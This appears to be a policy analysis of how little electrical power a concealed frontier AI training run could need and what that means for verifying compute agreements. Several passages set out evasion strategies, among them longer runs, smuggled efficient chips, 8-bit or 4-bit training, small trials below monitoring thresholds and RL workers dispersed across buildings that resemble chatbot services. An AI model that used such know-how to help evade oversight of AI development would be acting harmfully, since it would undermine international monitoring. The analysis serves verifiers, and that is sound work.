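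s + T₀ × e^(−gs)

The derivative with respect to s is 1 − g × T₀ × e^(−gs), which is zero when a run started after s years would take 1/g years. A run that would take 1/g years or less today finishes soonest if it starts now. A longer run finishes soonest if the operator waits until improved chips have cut its length to 1/g years.

The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). So g = ln 1.4 = 0.34, and 1/g is about three years. Stretched to three years, the baseline run on H100s draws about 17 megawatts. An operator who can buy newer chips gains nothing by stretching it further, because a run started later on those chips would finish sooner at the same power.

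That calculation holds the number of FLOP fixed. But an operator wants a capable model, and better training methods reduce the compute needed to train one. If methods also improve 3-fold a year, g rises to 0.34 + 1.10 = 1.44 and the limit falls to about eight months. That is close to Epoch AI's figure because the same term for training methods dominates both sums.

A site limited to 5 megawatts shows how much waiting can save, assuming the baseline budget and that the H100 is the best chip on sale today.

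| Plan at 5 MW | Wait | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now on H100s | none | 10.3 years | 10.3 years |
| Wait for better chips | 3.7 years | 3.0 years | 6.7 years |
| Wait for better chips and methods | 1.9 years | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |

With better methods, the operator needs about 6×10^25 FLOP instead of 5×10^26 to match the original model, which would put the run below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. A verifier would therefore be wrong to rule out a 5-megawatt site because the run would take ten years, at least if progress continued and the operator could benefit from it. The H100 is already several years old, so an operator buying chips in late 2026 would already have some of the improvement that comes from waiting.

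The three-year limit also appears if the operator fixes the finishing date and minimises power. The power needed is proportional to 1 / [e^(gs) × (D − s)], so minimising it means maximising the denominator, which is the same expression as in Epoch AI's derivation. With less than three years available, starting at once requires the least power. With five years, starting now would take 10.3 megawatts, while waiting two years and training for three would take 8.8. The saving is only 15%, so an operator who doubts future chip supplies might well start immediately.

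The argument's weak point is its assumption that the developer can get new chips and methods. A developer that owns H100s and can't get anything better has no hardware reason to stop at three years. One without access to other laboratories' research won't see a 3-fold improvement each year either, so the limit could be anywhere between eight months and three years. An agreement that slowed progress would also lengthen the longest sensible run, to about two years if, as Rahman assumes, yearly growth is 6% in hardware, 50% in training methods and 3% in spending.

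### Changing chips partway through

So far we have assumed that the operator uses the same chips throughout the run. But developers can load a saved copy of a half-trained model onto different hardware and continue training, which might remove the limit.

Sevilla and colleagues think swapping in newer chips during a run makes no difference to a developer with a fixed budget, since there is one best moment to spend the money. But if money keeps coming in, the developer can start early and spend each new sum on the newest chips, so rising budgets are no longer a reason to wait. When only hardware improves and budgets grow, swapping brings the best run length from 9.1 months back up to 3.55 years.

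Training methods are harder to change during a run because the developer settles much of the design at the start. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which hardware and budgets grow during the run but the methods stay fixed. At the 2022 growth rates, the best run length in this case is 10.2 months, less than four months longer than the 6.5 months without chip upgrades.

Training a new model from scratch can work better than continuing to upgrade an old one, as OpenAI found with its system for playing the video game Dota 2. Its engineers kept changing the system's design during training. They later trained a new copy from scratch with the final design, and it won 98% of games against the original after 20% of the training. They couldn't have started with that design, because they learned what worked from the longer run. A developer who keeps upgrading an old model may be using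 a lot of compute to build on a poor early design.

Replacing chips during the run does help a power-limited operator somewhat. If the operator of the two-year, 26-megawatt run replaced every chip halfway through with one that is 1.4 times as energy-efficient, the site could do the same work at 21.5 megawatts. Continuous replacement, with efficiency improving smoothly at the same rate, would lower that to about 18 megawatts. Real savings would be smaller because new chips tend to differ in memory, network speed and the number formats they handle well, so a model laid out for the old chips may not use the new ones fully. The operator would also have to buy and install a second set of many thousands of chips, giving outsiders more purchases and deliveries to notice.

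### What a long run costs

A longer run on fewer chips doesn't have more breakdowns. Rahman calculates from Meta's record that Llama 3's training had one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. The baseline takes about 350 million GPU-hours at any duration, so at that rate it should have about 7,000 interruptions whether it lasts 100 days or two years.

Ordinary faults are easier to handle in the two-year run because it uses fewer chips. With 20,000 chips, something would fail every two and a half hours, compared with every 21 minutes for the 100-day run's 145,000. Meta kept training productive more than 90% of the time, which means that each interruption took up at most about 19 minutes. At 19 minutes each, the two-year run would lose about an eighth of its time, while the 100-day run would make hardly any progress unless it recovered much faster.

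Meta's figures cover only 54 days, so they don't show how often chips fail in their second or third year of continuous work. An operator planning a run of several years would need spare chips, and might eventually find that nobody makes them any more.

Mistakes also waste more time in longer runs. Sevilla and colleagues point out that bugs sometimes force developers to throw away a half-finished run, which loses 50 days if the run was meant to last 100 days and a year if it was meant to last two years. They also borrow an idea from investment theory, that people who are unsure about the future should avoid committing money to long projects. They expect this to make real runs shorter than the lengths they calculated.

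A longer run may also produce a model that is out of date by the time it is finished. With training methods improving 3-fold a year, a rival starting at the end of a two-year run would need only a ninth of the compute to match a model trained with the methods of the first day. For the 5×10^26 FLOP baseline, that is less than 6×10^25 FLOP. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the performance of frontier models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. On that record, an operator who spent two years secretly training a model could finish with one weaker than an open model that anyone can download for free.

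A slow run loses value as other people train and publish better models, which is some comfort to a verifier. If an agreement stopped them, a slow, illegal run would keep its value for much longer, and its operator would have fewer new methods to wait for.

A long run also gives others more time to find it. Rahman argues that whistleblower programmes, inspections and financial intelligence make discovery more likely the longer an operation lasts, which pushes evaders towards shorter runs. Even a small monthly risk adds up. At a constant 2% a month, the chance of discovery is about 6% over 100 days, 22% over a year and 38% over two years.

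A small site should, however, face a lower monthly risk of discovery than a large one. If that risk were proportional to the site's power, the total risk would depend only on the energy used, so running at half the power for twice as long wouldn't change the chance of discovery. Satellite and thermal searches probably favour small sites more than a proportional risk would, since they find very little below a certain size. Whistleblowing probably favours them less, because a site with a tenth of the chips may still need more than a tenth of the staff, any of whom could report it at any time during the run. Rahman expects both pressures to operate and thinks that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would still choose runs close to the limits in Sevilla and colleagues' model. They would have the most reason to do so under an agreement that relies mainly on seeing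 large sites.

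## How far more efficient chips lower the power

Lengthening a training run spreads the same total energy over more time, while more efficient chips reduce the total. Doubling the useful FLOP a site performs per joule halves the power needed for a run of any given duration.

On paper, Nvidia's newest chips could finish the baseline run in 100 days on about 21 megawatts, compared with 188 megawatts for H100s. The newer hardware accounts for roughly a factor of two, and replacing 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit accounts for the rest. An operator who can't buy those chips, or can't train a good model in 8-bit arithmetic, needs a much larger site.

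### What sets FLOP per joule

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch and when it moves data. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a chip random numbers instead of constant ones changed its power draw by up to 100 watts, because random numbers make more transistors switch.

Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a chip. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, produces chips with 113 million. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's twofold density advantage to last through 2030.

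Memory also uses power. A chip keeps the model's parameters in memory stacks beside the processor and fetches them for every calculation. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but about twice the memory bandwidth. In a test that mostly moved data, Ujeniya and colleagues measured about 220 watts for the H200's memory and 125 watts for the H100's. When both chips multiplied matrices under the same power limit, the H200 was slightly slower because its memory left less power for the processor.

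The network also uses power, and a faster processor does not reduce that amount. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. By its figures, the network between racks uses about 150 watts per GPU, and the switches inside the racks use another 260.

The last factor is the number format. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so a chip can do more operations with the same power.

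### The chips on sale in late 2026

The table gives peak speeds in units of 10^15 FLOP per second. Facility power covers the chip and its share of the servers, network and cooling. For most rows it is 1.86 times the chip's power rating, the ratio of the baseline's 1.3 kilowatts to the H100's 700 watts. The last column divides peak speed by facility power, without accounting for utilisation losses. Dashes mark figures left out of the comparison.

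| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Facility power per chip | Trillion FLOP per joule (16-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.31 | – | – | 0.74 kW | 0.42 / – / – |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.99 | 2 | – | 1.3 kW | 0.76 / 1.5 / – |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.2 kW | 1.1 / 2.2 / 4.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2.5 kW | 1.6 / 7.0 / 14 |
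| Google, newest Omaha building (2026) | – | – | – | – | – / 2.3 / – |
| Huawei Ascend 910B (2022) | 0.38 | – | – | 0.74 kW | 0.51 / – / – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 0.75 | – | – | 1.3 kW | 0.58 / – / – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | – | 1 | 2 | 2.1 kW | – / 0.47 / 0.94 |

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the speeds and ratings of the older chips. NVIDIA publishes Rubin's speeds. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts these at about 3.5 times the GB200's in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, so the GB200's figures are Rubin's divided by 3.5. The Google row and the 950DT's power figure are Epoch AI's estimates for real sites, with 20% added for cooling and electrical losses.

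The table's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for Rubin is probably a little low. It comes from NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs, which relies on power management that works better for running models than for training them. NVIDIA rates a 72-GPU Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting, or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU before cooling. If Rubin racks draw 76% of their rating in training, as H100 servers did in Newkirk and colleagues' tests, facility power is about 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, not counting the network outside the rack.

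Part of Rubin's advantage comes from cooling. Its racks accept coolant at 45°C, and outside air can cool water to that temperature without chillers for much of the year. NVIDIA gives a PUE of 1.1 for Rubin systems and 1.25 for Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200.

Meta's planning figures can be used to check the table. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that Meta's data center could hold either 108,000 H100s or 74,000 GB200s at full power, and that the GB200s together would train models 1.7 times as fast as the H100s. The table implies they would be 1.5 times as fast. Meta planned to load its electrical system 8% more heavily with GB200s, which explains about half of the difference.

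### How fast efficiency improves

The 40% yearly improvement in energy efficiency applies to leading GPUs and doubles their efficiency in about two years. For a broader set of GPUs used in machine learning, Epoch AI finds a yearly improvement of 26%, which doubles efficiency in three years.

The efficiency of Nvidia's main chips has risen by less than 40% a year when the number format stays the same. 16-bit speed divided by rated power was 0.78 trillion FLOP per joule for the A100 and 2.25 trillion for the B200 four years later, a rise of about 30% a year. The next chip, the B300, fell back to 2.08 trillion because its power rose faster than its 16-bit speed. From the A100 to Rubin, the 16-bit efficiency in the table rises about 25% a year. Moving from 16-bit training on A100s to 8-bit training on Rubin brings the gain closer to 60% a year. Future gains therefore depend heavily on whether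 training can use even shorter number formats.

If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, a middle estimate, the power needed for a fixed compute budget falls by about 29% a year. A fixed threshold in FLOP therefore applies to smaller and smaller sites. The largest runs still need more power each year because their compute budgets keep growing, and Epoch AI expects them to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

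A verifier also has to guess which generation of chips an operator owns. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. The H100 is now older than that, so an analyst who assumes H100s will probably overestimate the size of the site that a well-supplied developer needs in late 2026.

### What shorter numbers save

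To multiply two numbers, a circuit has to combine each digit of one with each digit of the other, so halving the number of digits cuts the circuitry for multiplication by more than half. It also halves the traffic to memory and between chips. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed.

The H100 and GB200 follow this rule, but Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Nvidia made it 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 8-bit and 4-bit, but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit. The choice of format therefore matters more now, as the baseline run (100 days at 40% utilisation) shows.

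| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 188 MW | 94 MW | – |
| GB200 | 129 MW | 64 MW | 32 MW |
| Rubin | 90 MW | 21 MW | 10 MW |
| Ascend 910C | 250 MW | – | – |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 310 MW | 150 MW |

Utilisation is likely to be lower in the shorter formats, so they should save less power in practice. Developers keep some sensitive steps in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, and a chip that calculates faster sits idle more while data arrives from memory and the network. Ardestani and colleagues found that a GB200 gets near its peak speed only when it does many operations on each byte it fetches. At 30% utilisation, the 8-bit run on Rubin would need 28 megawatts.

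Making the numbers too short harms the model. The established choice is 16-bit arithmetic, which Meta used to train Llama 3. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for its V3 model in 8-bit. In trials on smaller models, this method kept the training error within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's, which is about as much as training varies by chance. V3 was a strong model, but it used only about a tenth of Llama 3's compute, so it doesn't show whether 8-bit works as well at Llama 3's scale.

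The evidence for 4-bit training is thinner. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit, keeping some layers in 16-bit. The model nearly matched an 8-bit version on standard tests, although its training error was 1–1.5% higher. The run used about 7×10^23 FLOP, one seven-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. It would be risky to assume that the method works at frontier scale, but a verifier can't safely rule it out. The table's 8-bit column is the safer guide to what a capable developer can do now.

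The savings from shorter number formats are nearly used up. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Once developers train in 4-bit arithmetic, later gains will have to come from better transistors, memory, networks and cooling.

### Two sites compared

The table compares two sites using estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, uses several generations of its own TPU chips. The difference between the chips appears in the last column, which gives the IT power each site needs for the equivalent of one H100.

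| Site or building | H100-equivalents | IT power | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, now | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW | 2.5 kW |
| Omaha, now | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 kW |
| – Building 1 (2024) | 40,000 | 79 MW | 2.0 kW |
| – Building 3 (2026) | 111,000 | 79 MW | 0.7 kW |
| – Building 5 (2028, projected) | 401,000 | 79 MW | 0.2 kW |
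| Omaha, late 2028 (projected) | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.44 kW |

The first building at Google's Omaha site needs about as much power per H100-equivalent as Horinger does today. The later buildings each draw the same 79 megawatts, but the fifth should have ten times the first one's computing capacity. The buildings could look much alike from a satellite, and an analyst who knew only a building's power could be wrong about its capacity by a factor of ten.

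Existing chips make the projection for Omaha more plausible. One Rubin GPU, which Nvidia already sells, equals almost nine H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so it needs about 0.28 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent. But the land for the fourth and fifth buildings was still empty in May 2026, so Epoch AI has to assume which chips will fill them. Its estimates for both sites combine satellite images, documents and a model of the cooling equipment with assumptions about chip efficiency, so the last column partly reflects those assumptions.

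Horinger should become less efficient as it grows. A building that Epoch AI expects to open in February 2028 will use Ascend 950 chips and should add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts each. According to Epoch AI, the new chip is weak because it depends mostly on SMIC, whereas TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, reportedly made many of the processor dies in the 910C. Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC's process would have produced fewer large dies without defects. The 950DT has half the H100's 8-bit speed. The power figure is uncertain because it depends on how many chips end up in an unfinished building.

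At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the whole of Horinger could do the baseline run in about 90 days. Google's third Omaha building could do it in 66 days on less than half the power.

An actor without access to the best chips needs a site several times larger for the same budget and duration. In 16-bit arithmetic, a site with 910Cs needs 2.8 times the power of one with Rubin GPUs. In 8-bit arithmetic, Horinger's present chips need about nine times the power of Rubin GPUs. Software widens the gap. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance at the same rated power. Export controls on chips therefore make a forbidden run both more expensive and easier to detect.

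But few large actors are completely cut off from Western chips. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even the low figure is twice what the baseline run needs in 16-bit arithmetic. A government that controlled these chips could put its most efficient ones in a hidden site and use domestic chips for ordinary work, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a hidden site's chips are only as efficient as the country's average.

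### Running chips below full power

An operator can also get more FLOP per joule from the chips it already has by running them more slowly. A chip's power depends on its clock speed and on the square of its voltage. A chip with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage, so its power falls faster than its speed. Administrators usually slow chips by setting a power cap, a limit in watts that the chip stays within by lowering its clock speed. The operator then adds chips to make up for the lost speed.

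An early experiment suggested that accepting slower training to save energy was a very favourable trade. In *Great Power, Great Responsibility*, McDonald, Li and colleagues (2022) capped Nvidia's older V100 chips at 150 watts instead of 250. Training took 6.8% longer on average but used 13.7% less energy.

Newer measurements are less encouraging for large training runs. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) trained language models on up to 32 H200s in 131 half-hour runs, capping each GPU's power at levels from 200 watts to the full 700. They divided the percentage fall in GPU power by the percentage fall in speed and averaged this ratio over the caps. A ratio of 2 means a 20% cut in power reduces speed by 10%.

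In pretraining, the ratio was between 1.17 and 1.67. It was highest, reaching up to 2.67, in fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. A cap slows the processor but leaves the memory at full speed, so jobs that mostly wait for memory lose little speed. Pretraining keeps the processor busier, so a cap slows it more.

These ratios count only the GPU's power. To see what a cap does to a whole site, let *a* be the GPU's share of the power used per chip, and suppose a cap lowers GPU power by a fraction *x* and speed by a fraction *y*. The operator adds chips until the site is as fast as before. If everything except the GPU draws the same power as before, the site's new power, as a share of the old, is

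(1 − a × x) / (1 − y)

This is less than 1 only if x / y is greater than 1 / a. Morrison and colleagues estimated that H100 servers' IT power was 1.74 times their GPU power, so for those servers x / y has to exceed 1.74. Cooling scales with IT power and doesn't affect the comparison. None of the pretraining averages reaches 1.74. With a ratio of 1.4, for example, cutting GPU power by 30% slows each chip by 21%. The operator would need 27% more chips, and the site would draw about 5% more power than before.

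These averages include very deep power caps, and mild ones do better. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering the GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its pretraining speed by 5%. Meta could then fit more GPUs into the same power budget and gain 9% in total throughput. At 900 watts, each GPU would be 12% slower and the total gain would fall to 6%, because every additional GPU needs its own network links, processors and storage. With the 1,000-watt limit, an operator could therefore finish a given run in the same time using about 5% more chips and 8% less power. This would lower the power for the baseline run on GB200s from 129 megawatts to about 118.

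These figures came from simulations. Meta had planned a limit of 960 watts but raised it to 1,020 after installing the chips, when measurements showed spare capacity, and this made training 2–3% faster. On H100s, a mild cap seems to save little power across the whole site. Ujeniya and colleagues found that each extra 100 watts between 500 and 700 made matrix multiplication about 10% faster. Going from 700 to 600 watts therefore cuts power by 14% and speed by 9%, a ratio of about 1.6, which is close to breaking even.

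Very low power caps waste energy even when only the GPU's consumption is counted. At 200 watts, the H200's memory uses so much of the permitted power that the processor slows drastically. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of running models on Blackwell GPUs, found a similarly sharp slowdown for single requests. Lowering the cap from 400 to 300 watts cut speed by a factor of 3.1 and raised the whole system's energy per token 2.5-fold. When the system handled several requests a second, the 300-watt cap used slightly less energy than the 400-watt cap, so the best setting depends on the workload.

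Setting the clock speed directly can save more energy than a power cap. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) reports better performance per watt from lower clock speeds than from power caps in a stress test on three generations of Nvidia chips, although the benefit varied more between workloads. The power drawn by the surrounding equipment limits this method in the same way. In a large training job, the operator also has to slow all the chips together, since one slow chip holds up the rest.

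Some of the power goes to calculations that contribute nothing to training. Meta runs dummy calculations during pauses to prevent the sudden swings in power draw that occur when thousands of GPUs pause together. These calculations draw up to 800 watts per GPU, slow training by less than 3%, and raise the energy needed for the same training.

NVIDIA advertises larger gains from power management, which it says can fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs at a given site. Much of the gain comes from holding less power in reserve. Operators normally set aside enough for every rack to reach its peak at once, but NVIDIA's software moves unused allowance between racks. In tests with models answering requests, NVIDIA lowered the power set aside for each rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts for the GB200 and from 136 to 101 for Rubin, without losing throughput. Training leaves less unused power to reclaim because it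 keeps the chips busier. A site managed this way would run closer to its installed capacity, so applying Epoch AI's usual 60–80% to a count of its cooling equipment could underestimate how much training it can do.

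## What else has to be powered besides the final run

The 188-megawatt baseline is for a developer who already knows which design, data and settings will produce a good model. Frontier companies have to find that out first, which takes more computing than the final run. They also need chips to serve their customers. An operator training one forbidden model has no customers and can copy some of the research, so it needs more power than the baseline but less than a frontier company uses.

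### How developers divide their computing

An AI company uses its computing power either for inference, which means running finished models for users, or for research and development (R&D). Besides the final run that produces a released model, R&D includes smaller trial runs, generating training data with models, basic research, and models the company never releases. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that a developer wants to be sure of its methods before committing to a large run.

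Companies rarely publish the split, so Epoch AI estimates it from spending.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% |

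Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on training and research from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years, so Epoch assumed two years and doubled it, for a total of $5 billion. It put the final runs of all released models at roughly $500 million. Most of that was GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million for GPT-4.5, but the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion, so the final runs' 9.6% share of total spending is a rough figure.

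Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted them to dollars, using assumed ranges for utilisation and chip prices. The final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving that model out lowers the share to about 12%, close to the shares for the other two companies in the paper.

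These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu warn that shares of FLOP would look different, because chips spend more time idle during research than during a final run. Spending is the better guide to a site's power, though, because a chip running a badly organised experiment costs as much per hour as any other and still draws electricity, although less while it sits idle.

Research compute has kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents working on R&D in 2025. The baseline run would use 145,000 of them for 100 days, or about 4% of the yearly capacity of all 900,000. Some R&D compute now goes to AI systems that do research themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026.

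A very large run takes chips away from these other uses. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible."

### How much experiments add to the site

If final runs are 9.6% of R&D, the other work takes 9.4 times as much computing as they do. The table applies each company's ratio to the baseline. The totals are somewhat too high because they are based on a chip drawing the same power in an experiment as in the final run.

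| Other R&D, as a multiple of the final run | Power if all of it happens in the same 100 days | Time if it happens in sequence at 188 MW | Power if spread evenly over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 MW | 100 days | 52 MW |
| Equal to the final run | 376 MW | 200 days | 103 MW |
| 3.4 times (MiniMax) | 830 MW | 1.2 years | 228 MW |
| 7.1 times (Z.ai) | 1,530 MW | 2.2 years | 419 MW |
| 9.4 times (OpenAI, 2024) | 1,960 MW | 2.9 years | 537 MW |

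The second column describes a company that works on its next model while it trains the current one. An operator who wants a single model has no reason to do that. Most of the experiments have to come before the final run, because they are used to decide how to do that run, and they can use the same chips. Peak power then stays at 188 megawatts, but the site operates for longer, with the same risks of discovery and outdated results as any long run.

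Experiments don't need to be in the same building either. A trial of 10^22 FLOP takes 16 H100s about 18 days at 40% utilisation and draws around 21 kilowatts, too little for an outside observer to notice. If an agreement regulates only large runs, a developer can run such trials legally and openly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP and 16 H100s, would cover many of them, but through declarations and inspections rather than remote detection.

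Experiments raise a programme's minimum power requirement only when the operator is in a hurry and has to keep everything at one site.

### What an imitator can skip

The ratios in the table come from companies trying to build something new, or at least competitive. Repeating a known result takes fewer experiments, because published papers, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and experienced staff already supply many of the answers.

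Developers have imitated some leading models with relatively few resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several laboratories followed within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth as much as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

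An imitator can also train on text that a stronger model has written, a method usually called distillation. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability to another model. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was one of several reasons. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

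Distillation has limits. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while the models DeepSeek distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Developers can also keep their strongest models private, so that others can't distil them. And a model that has to reason well across many kinds of task probably still needs a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

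The spending data only weakly support the idea that imitation reduces the need for experiments. If imitation removed most of that need, companies behind the frontier should put a much larger share of their R&D spending into final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's. But both companies want to sell competitive products, so they have reasons to experiment that a pure imitator lacks. MiniMax's other R&D spending is 3.4 times its final-run spending. For an operator reproducing an existing model, that ratio looks more like an upper limit than a typical value, and it could be well below one.

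An operator that starts from an open-weight model doesn't have to repeat the research or pretraining behind it. It needs computing only for further training, most of which would be reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months.

### Reinforcement learning needs more energy per FLOP

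Unlike pretraining, which uses existing text, reinforcement learning requires the model to write the text it learns from. The model receives a problem, such as a programming task, and produces many attempts at a solution, which takes most of the computing. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips then adjust the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

A chip generates text slowly because the model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it does little arithmetic on them before fetching them again. Generating many answers at once helps, but the chip still spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. In pretraining, by contrast, it processes thousands of tokens together.

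Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining at the two Chinese companies. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning needs about 2.3 times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining under the main-text assumption, and about 7 times as much under the appendix one. The gap between the two suggests that outsiders know little about actual utilisation.

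The next table applies both ratios to the baseline, keeping the total at 5×10^26 FLOP and the duration at 100 days.

| Reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP | Power if it needs 2.3 times the chip time | Power if it needs 7 times the chip time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 188 MW | 188 MW |
| 10% | 212 MW | 301 MW |
| 50% | 310 MW | 752 MW |

The power figures are upper limits because chips draw less power while waiting, as Morrison and colleagues found when they measured Olmo 3. Energy per FLOP therefore rises less than chip time does.

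An even split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is realistic for a leading model. Transformer reported in 2025 that post-training was becoming comparable in cost to pretraining. For a run that is half reinforcement learning, the usual formula with u = 0.4 could therefore underestimate the chips needed by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

As with experiments, an operator can take longer instead of using a larger site. On the baseline's 145,000 H100s, pretraining with half the budget takes 50 days. Reinforcement learning with the other half takes another 115 days at the lower ratio and nearly a year at the higher one.

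Reinforcement learning also gives an operator less reason to keep all the chips together. Chips that write answers don't have to combine their results at every step, as pretraining chips do. They receive an updated copy of the model from time to time and send back text, so they could be spread across several smaller buildings. Their work is also hard to tell apart from that of an ordinary chatbot service, which runs models in the same way. A verifier who found such a building would probably need access to its software to know whether it was being used for training.

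### A fixed capability needs less computing each year

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in training methods. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. A central estimate is a factor of 3.

The estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range as Epoch AI, 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate that most affects this result is 3.2-fold a year, but it is for running models. It uses the prices of open-weight models to measure how fast the computing needed to reach a fixed GPQA score has fallen, after subtracting hardware improvements. The other three estimates are for training, which is what matters for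 the size of a training site.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher figure. It combines many tests into one capability score, compares that score with each model's training compute and release date, and attributes the improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. Among the models with the best methods at each date, progress was about 9-fold a year, with estimates ranging from 3-fold to 40-fold.

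The disagreement may arise partly because the gains depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern methods with the LSTM, the standard design for language models before the Transformer. At around 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. When the results are extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP, the switch to the Transformer alone cuts it by a factor of 352. That switch accounts for 72% of the progress up to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from better balancing model size and amount of data.

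If this is right, the 3-fold yearly gain is an average over a few large jumps rather than a steady rate, and the next jump could come soon or not for years. It also suggests that such methods save less on smaller runs, so extrapolating the trend to very small sites is risky.

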